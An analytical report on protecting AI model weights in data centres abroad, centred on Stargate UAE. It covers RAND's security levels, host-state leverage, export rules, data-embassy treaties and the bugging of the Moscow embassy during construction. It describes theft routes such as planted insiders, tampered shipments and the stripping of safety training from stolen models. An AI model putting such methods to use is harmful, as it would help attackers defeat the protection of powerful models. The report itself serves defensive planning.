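# Securing AI Model Weights in Data Centres on Potentially Hostile Territory

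## Model weights, overseas data centres and who might steal from them

Securing model weights abroad means preventing anyone from copying a trained AI model out of a data centre in another country. The weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and together they encode nearly everything the model can do. Most of the field's vocabulary still comes from a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which put the weights of a leading model at terabytes of storage. That much data is hard to send over a network unnoticed, but it fits on a few drives that someone could carry out of the building.

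Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for a model to process a thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Both models are now old, but the gap explains why someone would steal weights. A thief avoids the expense of the data, the research and the training run, but still needs accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models run, and a description of how the model's layers fit together. RAND thinks an attacker might work out that description from the weights themselves.

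A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, because a copy runs on any suitable machine without contacting the developer, and whoever holds it can copy it again. By mid-2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model that had leaked irretrievably, and possibly a second; its references point to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, adds that a thief can remove the safety training a developer put in before release, so that the stolen model does things the original would refuse. Newer models soon overtake a stolen one, so lasting access inside a data centre, which also yields the next model, is worth more to a thief than any single copy.

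Weights have to be wherever the model runs. To produce each token, the accelerators put the user's text through a long series of multiplications by the weights, which must be in the accelerators' own memory. A developer can encrypt the weights on disk and in transit, but ordinary chips need them unencrypted during the calculation. A company that wants to answer users' questions from a data centre in Abu Dhabi must therefore keep a copy of the weights there.

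The usual reason given for answering queries from overseas data centres is to reduce delay, but electricity, money and permits probably matter more. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that inference, the work of answering queries with a finished model, benefits from being near users, while training can happen almost anywhere. But light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so the roughly 11,000 kilometres between Abu Dhabi and the American east coast add about a tenth of a second to a round trip, which few people would notice in a reply that takes several seconds to write. Brookings also describes American grid connections that can take years and county moratoriums on new data centres, while Gulf states have cheap energy, permissive siting rules and sovereign wealth to invest. If delay is the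 weaker reason, a developer has some freedom over which models to send overseas.

### Stargate UAE

The largest project of this kind is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of capacity, where American cloud companies could serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometres. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the cluster as the first foreign site of Stargate, the company's infrastructure programme, and the UAE partnership as the first of ten it hoped to sign with countries.

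Several companies share the work, and how they divide it affects security. According to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides networking and network security. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reports that G42 also pays for the buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in a research group's directory of data centres, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips. If so, OpenAI would be running its most valuable property on chips and in buildings that belong to another company. G42 is also close to the state, since Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that it is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed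 al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

American and Emirati officials promised safeguards. The Commerce Department's announcement reserves the computing power for American cloud companies and approved providers, and commits both governments to better checks on customers. These promises cover who may rent the machines and where the chips may go, but not who may have physical access to the machines. Neither SoftBank's nor OpenAI's announcement names the employer of the guards, electricians and repair technicians.

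Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to draw 200 megawatts, have computing power equal to about 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and cost $7.6 billion. It projects that the site will reach the full gigawatt in January 2028, with computing power equal to 2.02 million H100s and a cost of $37.9 billion. Computing power grows eightfold while electricity use grows fivefold, so Epoch AI evidently assumes that the later halls will use newer chips. The number of physical chips is smaller than the H100 equivalents. Epoch AI also notes that reported export agreements would let G42 or Oracle acquire about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

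On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction with no capacity running, although its latest satellite image was a year old. Three weeks later *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete and that a separate 100-megawatt centre in Ajman, another emirate, was about to follow. The completed buildings may not have been operating yet, but by the end of 2026 protecting weights in Abu Dhabi had become a practical problem.

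After Iranian strikes damaged data centres in the Gulf in March, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading the project across many sites would make it harder to destroy from the air, but the weights would be harder to guard because every site that serves a model needs its own copy, staff and perimeter. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is also going ahead with plans for more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity.

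### Three grades of host

"Potentially adversarial territory" covers very different places. The least adversarial is an ally with its own intelligence service. Such a state does not want to harm the developer's country, but it has its own interests and its own laws on access to data. Brookings points out that even close allies have legal and intelligence frameworks that do not always match American interests. An ally's intelligence service might want to know what a model can do before its government buys it, or might want a copy in case the United States later restricts access.

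The middle grade is a partner with ties to a rival power, and the UAE is the best documented example. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, says the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether G42 was fit to receive advanced American technology. American officials worried about the company's past business with Chinese firms, its Chinese telecommunications equipment and the chance that the American technology would end up in Beijing. G42 then cut its exposure to China, replaced Chinese technology and accepted security conditions, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Supporters of sharing the technology argued that refusing would have pushed Abu Dhabi towards Beijing.

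*Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UAE became the first Arab state in A:5, a group of trusted partners for American exports. G42 no longer needs licences for AI chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The new status reflects a judgement about the government's alignment, so anyone responsible for a particular data centre still has to check who built it.

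The third grade is an openly hostile state. No American developer would choose to build in one, but a site can end up in one after a coup, an invasion or a broken alliance. RAND's list of physical ways to steal weights includes "armed break-in" and "military takeover". A data centre takes years to build and cannot be moved, and a government's alliances can change in a week, so a sensible plan for a site in the first or second grade includes some provision for the third.

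### Theft by the host and theft through the host

In all three grades, the thief may be the host state or a third country working through the host's people and suppliers. The two call for different defences. The host's police and counter-intelligence officers can help protect the weights from a third country by vetting contractors, watching foreign embassies and arresting spies. But if the host is the thief, those officers are the threat, and the details a developer shares with them about its security help them defeat it.

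The host also has stronger reasons not to steal than a third country does. If a developer catches it, the host stands to lose its chip supply, its investors and its reputation as a safe place for foreign technology, and the UAE has staked a great deal on all three. A third country risks little of this and leaves the host to take the blame. At a site such as Stargate UAE, theft by a third country may therefore be more likely than theft by the host, although theft by the host may be harder to stop. Nobody has published evidence that would allow an estimate of how likely either is.

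Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, explain how a third country might steal weights from an overseas data centre. By their figures, more than 90 per cent of public data centres rent space to several companies at once, though these hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A Chinese company's servers can sit one rack away from an American company's. Technicians swap servers constantly, and many are local contractors on short terms, so a spy among them could plant a device or replace a component with an altered one. American regulators have fewer tools to prevent this overseas than at home. Shah and Feldman cite no case in which a neighbouring tenant stole weights this way, so their argument rests on the opportunity for such theft. Stargate UAE's restriction on customers should remove much of the risk from neighbouring tenants, but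 it does not address contractors or altered parts. RAND also lists the older methods of bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired.

### What a host controls

A hacker in another country has to find a flaw in an externally accessible system, but a host state has other ways in from the day the developer signs the lease.

Through its planning offices and state companies, the host state sees the data centre's drawings, approves the builders and decides who occupies the plot next door, where an eavesdropper would want to put a receiver. It also issues visas, licenses trades and can put pressure on the families of local employees. Its customs service can hold any crate of servers for a few days, tamper with the contents and return it with the seals apparently intact.

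Control of the electricity supply also gives a host country leverage over a data centre. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. A load of that size ties a site closely to the host's energy system. The host could cause a power failure that brings repair crews into the building, or threaten one in a negotiation.

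Police in the host country can also seal a building, detain an engineer or fail to investigate a burglary, and courts can authorise what would otherwise be theft. Brookings warns that host governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, and a developer that refuses a valid order may be committing a crime in the country where its staff live.

Many of these powers are hard to use unnoticed. A raid or a court order alerts the developer, which then has a chance to cut connections and erase keys. A host that wants to copy weights without losing the developer's trust has to act quietly, through builders, customs inspections or repair crews. Most of the difficulty in securing such a site is in guarding against these quieter methods.

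### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

The common measure of how well a developer protects its weights is the set of five security levels in RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number and includes everything in the levels below it.

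| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic encryption, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Sweeps for unauthorised devices, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
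| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services, which can mount over 100 a year | Confidential computing (encryption that hides data even while a chip works on it), hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Completely isolated storage, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

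RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the industry group behind the later SL5 Standard, informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3. Both the estimate and the RAND report are old by the standards of the field. Thiergart was already pointing to a previously unknown Linux kernel flaw found with an OpenAI model. RAND had treated a large stock of such flaws as a mark of state attackers, but an attacker with a good model may no longer need state backing to build one.

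RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret, and it warns that developers will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could therefore implement the same measures as an SL4 site in Texas and be less secure. SL5 poses a further problem abroad because it depends on isolation, while an overseas site exists to serve customers. RAND exempted production use from its demand for complete isolation and called for new hardware to protect models in service. A year later, Thiergart still listed whether a developer could serve a model at SL5 as an open question.

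SL5 requires, among other things, protection equivalent to what the United States demands for Top Secret and "sensitive compartmented" information, its most closely held intelligence. Embassies are the best documented places where governments have tried to protect such material on land that another state controls. Like an overseas data centre, they had to contend with the host's labourers, customs officers, power supply and police, and some failed to keep their secrets. The public record covers those failures and the American rules for secret facilities abroad, whereas no developer has published an account of an attack on weights at an overseas site. The comparison is imperfect. The Vienna Convention of 1961 bars the host's agents from entering an embassy without consent, a protection that a commercial data centre lacks. An embassy's secrets also fill only a few rooms and accumulate daily,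 so a listening device has to work for years to collect them, while a model is complete on the day it arrives.

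## Choosing which models to place abroad and under what law

Nobody can steal a model from an overseas site if the developer never sent it there. The first security decision, before choosing a builder or locks, is therefore which models to send to which country. Brookings asks a similar policy question about which assets and workloads can go in which jurisdictions and under what conditions. Its researchers gave themselves nine months from August 2026 to work out a framework.

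### What a thief would gain

Besides the finished weights, a site that trains a new model holds checkpoints (partly trained copies saved during the run in case something fails), training data, code, and records of which methods worked. A thief there could get the next model before its developer releases it, along with much of what is needed to build the one after. Research exposes nearly as much, because researchers run unreleased models to test them and compare new methods. Brookings groups inference for research with training as the work most exposed to the risks of an overseas site. Neither has customers waiting for a reply, so a developer that keeps both at home gives up only the foreign site's power and money.

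A site that only answers customers' queries needs the finished weights and the software to run them. The theft of the newest model from such a site would still be a serious loss, but the thief would not learn how the developer made it.

Models quickly lose value to a thief as they age. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability halves about every eight months. On that trend, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computation. Rivals can also catch up sooner. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a little more than four months after o1's release. Egan also describes distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Any customer can attempt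 this without access to the weights, so placing a small, cheap model abroad may expose little beyond what a determined customer could already approximate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US Commerce Department export rule, set a lower limit on which models it controlled. It exempted closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were less capable than the best open model, whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning was that nobody has an incentive to steal a model when a better one is free. This limit rises each time someone publishes a stronger open model, so weights already stored in Abu Dhabi become less sensitive.

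The rule compared models by their combined scores on widely used benchmarks, which is too coarse for a developer's own decision. A model with a middling average could still be unusually good at finding software flaws or planning work with pathogens. A stolen model also keeps its abilities after it goes out of date, and the bureau gave the example of a terrorist group that obtains a model's weights and so has its full capabilities permanently. The theft of such a model stops mattering commercially when competitors overtake it, but the model stays dangerous until equally capable help is freely available or defences have caught up. Before sending an older model abroad, a developer should test it separately for dangerous skills rather than rely on its age.

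A developer can also send no weights abroad. A customer in Dubai can query a model in Virginia with about a tenth of a second of added delay, and the 2025 rule put no new restrictions on this kind of remote access. Some customers cannot use a model remotely because their governments require certain data to stay in the country. For them, a developer could keep a less sensitive model on local machines and serve everyone else from its home country.

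Someone has to enforce the developer's decision after the site opens, because the same accelerators can train models, run experiments or serve customers. There will also be commercial pressure to load the newest model onto machines approved for an older one.

### The legal difference from an embassy

Once weights are in another country, that country's law determines who may demand them. Embassies are an exception. Article 22 of the Vienna Convention bars the host's agents from entering an embassy, rules out court-ordered searches and seizures there, and obliges the host to protect the premises from intruders. Article 24 makes the embassy's archives inviolable wherever they are. Article 27 forbids the host to open or detain the diplomatic bag, which an embassy can use to bring in documents and official equipment. Article 45 obliges the host to respect the premises and archives even if the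 two countries break off relations or go to war.

A company's data centre has no such protection against warrants and data demands, and the state can also expropriate the whole site. International law generally entitles a foreign owner to compensation for expropriation, but compensation would not undo the copying of a model. A developer also could not gain an embassy's immunity by putting its servers inside one, because the Convention bars uses of the premises that are incompatible with the mission's functions.

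Immunity also gives limited protection against spying. It did not stop Soviet workers from hiding listening devices in the new American embassy in Moscow, which they helped build under a 1972 agreement. It does prevent lawful compulsion, which a data centre must guard against in some other way.

A host government can direct an order at anyone able to carry it out, whether that is the landlord, the operator or a single engineer with an administrator's password. A landlord's contractual promise to refuse offers little protection, because a private agreement does not normally excuse anyone from obeying a valid order. It is safer to ensure that nobody within the government's reach holds the keys that decrypt the weights. Local staff then cannot hand over a usable copy, even under pressure. The government could still order changes to how the site operates, or punish the company for this arrangement.

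Some governments can issue such orders even when the data centre is in another country. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) traces G42's security work to the American Cloud Act of 2018, which requires American technology companies to hand over customer information for criminal investigations even if they store it abroad. China has comparable laws, and the UAE saw both countries' laws as eroding its control over its own data. Anyone protecting weights therefore has to consider the nationality of each company with access to them as well as the country where they are stored.

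### What a data embassy would add

A few governments have tried to give servers some of an embassy's protection. Estonia, which keeps many of its state registers only in digital form, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to store backup copies in a state-owned data centre there. The agreement makes Estonia's space inviolable and exempts its equipment and data from search and seizure. A server room abroad is not a diplomatic mission, so the two countries needed a new treaty, which borrows heavily from the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations.

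Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in 2025. Its draft Global AI Hub Law described three kinds of site:

- a data centre for a foreign government's own use, with immunities set by treaty;
- a data centre that a private operator runs under a foreign country's law, again by agreement between the two governments;
- a Saudi provider's ordinary data centre, where a designated foreign country's law would govern customers' content.

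An American AI developer would probably want the second kind, but that goes well beyond the Estonian precedent. Estonia was protecting its own public records, whereas a developer would be asking for immunity for a commercial product. The US government would have to negotiate the terms, and the host would have to give up its courts' authority over one of the largest industrial sites in the country.

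Such a data embassy agreement would help against a host's open use of legal power, but not against quieter methods. It could shield the weights from warrants, data demands and creditors' claims, and could restrict expropriation. It would also make any forced entry a public breach of a treaty with the United States. But the host would still control the power supply, visas and neighbouring land, and its customs officers could still open shipments unless the treaty gave those shipments something like the status of a diplomatic bag. The agreement would not protect against a third country's spy among the technicians, and could make one harder to catch because local police would need permission to enter.

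### American rules on weights and on chips

The January 2025 framework is the only American export rule written specifically for model weights. It required a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if the model was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. Officials would refuse licences by default outside the United States and 18 listed allies, including Japan, Germany and Britain. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that even one diversion could do extreme harm.

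Under an exception to the rule, a company headquartered in the United States or a listed ally could hold such weights in most other countries without a licence if it met certain security requirements. OpenAI could probably have run its newest model in Abu Dhabi under this exception, while a transfer of the same weights to G42 would have faced a presumption of refusal. Under the rule's broadest authorisation for data centres, an American company could place up to half of its AI computing power outside the United States, but no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside the allied group.

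Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, established that Commerce had only stopped enforcing the rule, which was still legally in effect, including its control on weights. Commerce formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that nobody had ever enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the repeal removed the export classification for model weights. Other controls, on particular users and uses, remain.

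In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch 2025, Bloomberg) reported that the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which officials were still discussing with the companies. Commerce did not publish those requirements. Two months later the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that supports the deals, asked it to publish them, arguing that investors needed to know the standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries.

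The UAE's change of status came in July 2026. Much of the press described it as free access to advanced chips for the whole country, a reading that National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) disputes. The text of the rule, in Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), supports the narrower reading. Only three groups can receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

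- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies or contractors;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless officials act;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft.

The two Emirati companies must become American companies by that April date or apply again to keep their approval. A developer planning a ten-year site on G42's chips should therefore treat the present arrangement as temporary. The rule has no provision on model weights and sets no security standard for the buildings that house the chips. It helps site security most directly by making it easier for the listed American companies to import equipment such as thermal imaging cameras.

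The rule that repealed the weights control in November 2026 also tightened the controls on chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if it gives Chinese companies access to a significant volume of computing power. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of the bureau's performance measure, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s. This licence requirement limits who can rent the machines but does not require operators to prevent anyone from copying the models on them.

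### What is public about protecting the weights

Most of the published safeguards in the UAE likewise concern where chips are and who uses them. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a monitoring system that G42 is piloting, which uses cryptography to track every workload on its clusters so that American partners can check who is running it. The system could expose a Chinese company renting time under a false name, but it would not necessarily detect a technician copying the weights onto a drive. The embassy also cites an agreement between G42 and Microsoft, involving both governments, that sets binding standards for cybersecurity and data protection, but gives no detail on weights.

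Some measures against chip diversion could also protect model weights. G42 told Semafor that its security was meant to prevent diversion or misuse of chips. The article describes screening of workers and visitors, hardware only from Western countries, and computing equipment physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems. The separation would make it harder for an attacker to get from a badly secured camera to the servers holding a model. G42 also bars Chinese nationals from working in its data centres, but a Chinese intelligence service can still recruit people of other nationalities.

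CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* is a report by American researchers who toured a G42 and Microsoft data centre in late 2024, on a trip that the UAE's embassy helped to arrange. Company representatives told them that the data centre's security matched typical American commercial practice, and they found no evidence to the contrary. This is reassuring about G42's competence, but it is little evidence that the data centre could resist a state. Thiergart estimates that even the leading AI developers were still below RAND's state-resistant levels in 2025. The CSIS researchers doubted whether commercial-grade controls would be enough in either country.

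Commerce may well have imposed strict conditions on weights in private licences or agreements. Without seeing the text, a developer cannot count on those conditions, and customers or lawmakers cannot check them.

### The dispute over building in the Gulf

Supporters of Gulf data centres point to the scale of investment AI requires. The UAE Embassy cites a $1.4 trillion commitment to the partnership with the United States, and quotes Brett McGurk, a former White House official now advising Cisco, who doubts that America can win the AI race without partners that can supply capital and energy. The Middle East Institute argues that the country with the most computing power will lead, and that the United States should add Gulf capacity to its own to stay ahead of China. It also expects countries that have a clear way to obtain American technology to choose it over Chinese alternatives.

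Some evidence suggests that access to chips changes behaviour. A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had thrown out Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched some of the removal. The break with China was only partial, however. CSIS cites a Bloomberg report that G42's Chinese investments went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund under the same national security adviser. And e&, a state telecommunications company that then owned 40 per cent of the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, had signed a new memorandum with the Chinese company Huawei earlier that year.

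Critics think the United States has given up too much control. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the July rule removed the government's means of imposing security conditions on G42, and that weights may become harder to protect because Washington has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. It also warns that the change would lift limits on Chinese companies' remote access. The November rule has since partly addressed the concern about remote access, but not the one about weights.

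Just Security also questions the economics. Before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, so the Gulf's advantage in speed was small. Just Security calculates that with a six-month delay, 10 per cent higher construction costs and war insurance, returns in the UAE would probably fall below American ones. Brookings adds that the United States already has one of the world's fastest times to power, despite delays in some regions, and that developers there are increasingly building their own generators on site. In the longer term, it worries about dependency, since a host could use billions of dollars of immovable infrastructure as leverage in a dispute. Supporters argue that the United States has leverage over the host, because the host needs American chips. Both sides can have leverage over the same site, and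 because chips age faster than buildings, the supplier keeps some of its leverage as long as it can refuse replacements.

The two sides are closer on weights than on chips. Egan supports the Gulf partnerships to keep "swing states" from aligning with China, but would still train the most advanced models only in the United States and its closest allies and offer other partners less advanced computing power. The arguments about electricity, capital and Chinese influence can justify a large data centre in Abu Dhabi even if the newest model does not run there. Waiting about one model generation before running a model there would preserve much of the benefit. The January 2025 framework set a similar lag for hardware by allowing approved companies in partner countries to build clusters about 12 months behind what the most advanced models would need.

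A developer could start from the defaults below, which are judgements and not tested rules.

| Workload | Ally with its own intelligence service | Partner with ties to a rival | Host that has turned hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | Closest allies only, with protection against state attackers | Keep at home | Stop the run and destroy every copy, including checkpoints |
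| Research on unreleased models | Closest allies only, with the same protection as training | Keep at home | Destroy every copy, along with code and results |
| Serving the newest model | Yes, if the site can resist state attackers and only the developer holds the keys | Serve over the network from home until independent testers show that the site can resist state attackers | Destroy the weights and withdraw the keys |
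| Serving a model about a generation old but still ahead of open ones | Yes, with keys held outside the country | Yes, if tests find no exceptional dangerous skills and the keys stay outside the country | Destroy the weights and withdraw the keys |
| Serving a model no better than the best open one | Yes, with good commercial security | Yes, with good commercial security | Give priority to staff and customers' data |

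## How the Moscow embassy was bugged during construction

A site's ability to resist a state depends partly on who built it, because builders can hide devices in walls and beams before any guard starts work. The best documented case is the American embassy office building in Moscow, known as the chancery, which Soviet workers began in 1979 and American workers finished in 2000. During construction, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built listening equipment into the frame, although American officials had expected an attempt and had several chances to prevent it.

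### The agreements of 1969 and 1972

Since 1953 American diplomats in Moscow had worked in a cramped converted apartment building, and the Soviet Union wanted a larger embassy in Washington. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the two governments agreed in May 1969 to exchange sites on free 85-year leases. The Americans got 10 acres behind their old embassy, and the Soviets got 12 acres on Mount Alto, a hill in Washington. The governments gave themselves 120 days to agree on how to build the embassies, but took more than three years.

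Soviet negotiators first asked for their usual terms, under which a Soviet contractor would control all the work. The Americans proposed dividing the work, and both sides signed an agreement to do so on 4 December 1972. In each capital, the host country would lay the foundations and put up the structure with its own materials. The embassy's owner would choose the materials for everything else and supervise the host's workers as they installed them. The owner would use its own workers only for the interiors of the top four of the eight floors.

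American officials evidently thought the danger lay in the rooms rather than the building's frame. Arthur Hartman, ambassador in Moscow from 1981 to 1987, recalled in a 1999 interview published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories, that they expected to protect themselves by building secure rooms inside. Hartman also said that Walter Stoessel, a senior State Department official, objected to letting the Soviets prefabricate parts off-site. The Soviet ambassador complained to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the department was being difficult about an agreement the Soviet leader wanted to sign on an upcoming visit, and Kissinger ordered the department to sign.

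Hyde (1990), in *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, uses the State Department's internal documents to explain why it accepted Soviet labour. Hyde was the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee. The department reasoned that if Americans built the Moscow embassy, the Soviets could bring their own builders to Washington, and some might be spies. Soviet workers might also cost less, and Soviet contractors had built every other foreign embassy in Moscow. Hyde concluded from the last point that other Western governments had made the same mistake.

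The two sides took until 1977 to settle the details. President Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, wanted only American citizens to build the embassy, and wanted them to take lie-detector tests when they came home. Turner told Time that Carter approved the idea but the State and Defense departments blocked it.

The United States also gave up its main bargaining advantage. The 1972 agreement required both countries to occupy their new chanceries at the same time, and State Department officers had stressed the importance of building them in parallel. In March 1977, according to Hyde, the department let the Soviets start building in Washington. By the time it secured a contract for Moscow in 1979, the Soviet housing on Mount Alto was nearly finished, and the department let Soviet diplomats move in. When the Soviet contractor later broke the contract's terms, the Americans had little left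 to withhold. The contract also limited the department to nine supervisors on site, and sometimes only five were present.

### Two building sites under one agreement

The same agreement governed both embassies, so its terms alone cannot explain why one side protected its building better. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares how each government supervised its site.

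| | Soviet embassy in Washington | American embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site | Precast parts, which Soviet workers made elsewhere with no American present |
| Drawings | Rooms marked only as "office area"; plans changed without warning during bidding | Nearly every office labelled by name |
| Supervision | About 30 monitors for 100 American workers | 20 to 30 monitors for 600 to 800 Soviet workers |
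| Materials | Full inspection on site, with work often stopping over doubts | Looser inspection, with priority given to the pace of work |
| Workers' movements | Fixed daily schedule and strict badge checks | No effective system |
| Perimeter | Tight security, with cameras inside and outside the buildings | Sensors and cameras that "mishaps" soon disabled |

The Soviets had one monitor for every three or four workers, while the Americans had one for every 20 to 40. The American monitors were Seabees, members of the US Navy's construction force. More Seabees could not have made up for the use of precast concrete, because an inspector can see what goes into a column as workers pour it, but not when it arrives finished. The Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* (1989), a paper from a conservative think tank, says American officials believed a Soviet claim that local building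 practice ruled out pouring concrete on site. In Washington, the Soviets insisted that components be made on site under KGB supervision.

The labelled drawings showed the KGB which rooms were worth the most effort. One of the American contractor's design engineers was also a Soviet émigré, who returned to the Soviet Union soon after finishing the job. Investigators never established whether the engineer worked for the KGB. The State Department was lax about vetting designers for other posts too. GAO's *Embassy Blueprints* (1987), an audit for Congress, found that 10 of the 16 firms designing communications centres for American diplomatic posts lacked the required security clearance.

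### Warnings from 1979 to 1985

The Senate committee gave inconsistent dates for the first warnings that the Soviets were bugging the building. One passage mentions clear warnings from 1979, and another mentions indications from 1982. The committee did not describe the evidence behind either date, but the dates probably refer to different kinds of knowledge.

Robert Lamb, the State Department's head of diplomatic security, told Congress in April 1987 that the United States had known of bugging as early as 1979, according to the NZPA news agency report *U.S. knew embassy was being bugged*. According to the Heritage Foundation, Lamb explained that officials had expected the Soviets to plant bugs and had planned how to find them. Officials in 1979 apparently treated bugging as a nuisance they could deal with later.

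A much more specific warning came in 1980 from Victor Sheymov, a KGB officer who had defected. Hyde writes that about six months after work began on the foundations, Sheymov repeatedly urged the Americans to stop building. He said the KGB would embed devices in the concrete and steel beams. It would also tunnel to the foundations and, once the walls were up, pass microphones and cameras through the building as far as the top floor. It would put a third set of devices in furniture and equipment as opportunities arose.

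American intelligence first confirmed Sheymov's account independently in 1982, which probably explains the committee's later date. That year the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, also sent specialists to Moscow. According to the agency's own history, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012), they found a chancery "honeycombed with insecurities". The FBI then investigated and confirmed that the problem was serious, and officials briefed President Reagan.

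Soviet workers nevertheless stayed on the site until August 1985. Some people blamed the State Department, which wanted its new offices and dreaded reopening the agreement with Moscow. Others blamed the intelligence agencies for believing that they could find every bug. Hyde thought both were probably at fault. Hartman recalled that nobody in Washington was coordinating the builders with the intelligence agencies, and that the builders did not care what the Soviets might be installing. A study by James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary and CIA director, concluded that the bugging had been "both foreseeable and foreseen".

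Lamb later said the government had not foreseen that the Soviets would use the structure itself for bugging. This is hard to reconcile with Sheymov's warning about the concrete and beams. Lamb may have meant that officials expected separate devices hidden in the frame but did not expect the frame to work as part of the equipment. Or the warning may never have reached the people who planned the search.

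### What inspectors found in the structure

On 17 August 1985, with the building about 65 per cent complete, the American project director suspended the work and locked the Soviet workers out. According to the U.S. State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* (2011), American officials had found steel reinforcing bars altered to serve as antennas, discovered unauthorised changes to the roof, and caught workers putting objects into the concrete.

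The thorough search began only then. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes teams working around the clock in an unfinished and often unheated building. They worked in silence because they assumed some of the bugs were live, and often in the dark because the power failed. They found devices where steel beams had been welded together, and a power source shaped like a bow tie, which they named "batwing", inside one wall. The inspectors suspected that the KGB was monitoring the bugs from a nearby church, which had a good view of the site and where lights went on at odd hours.

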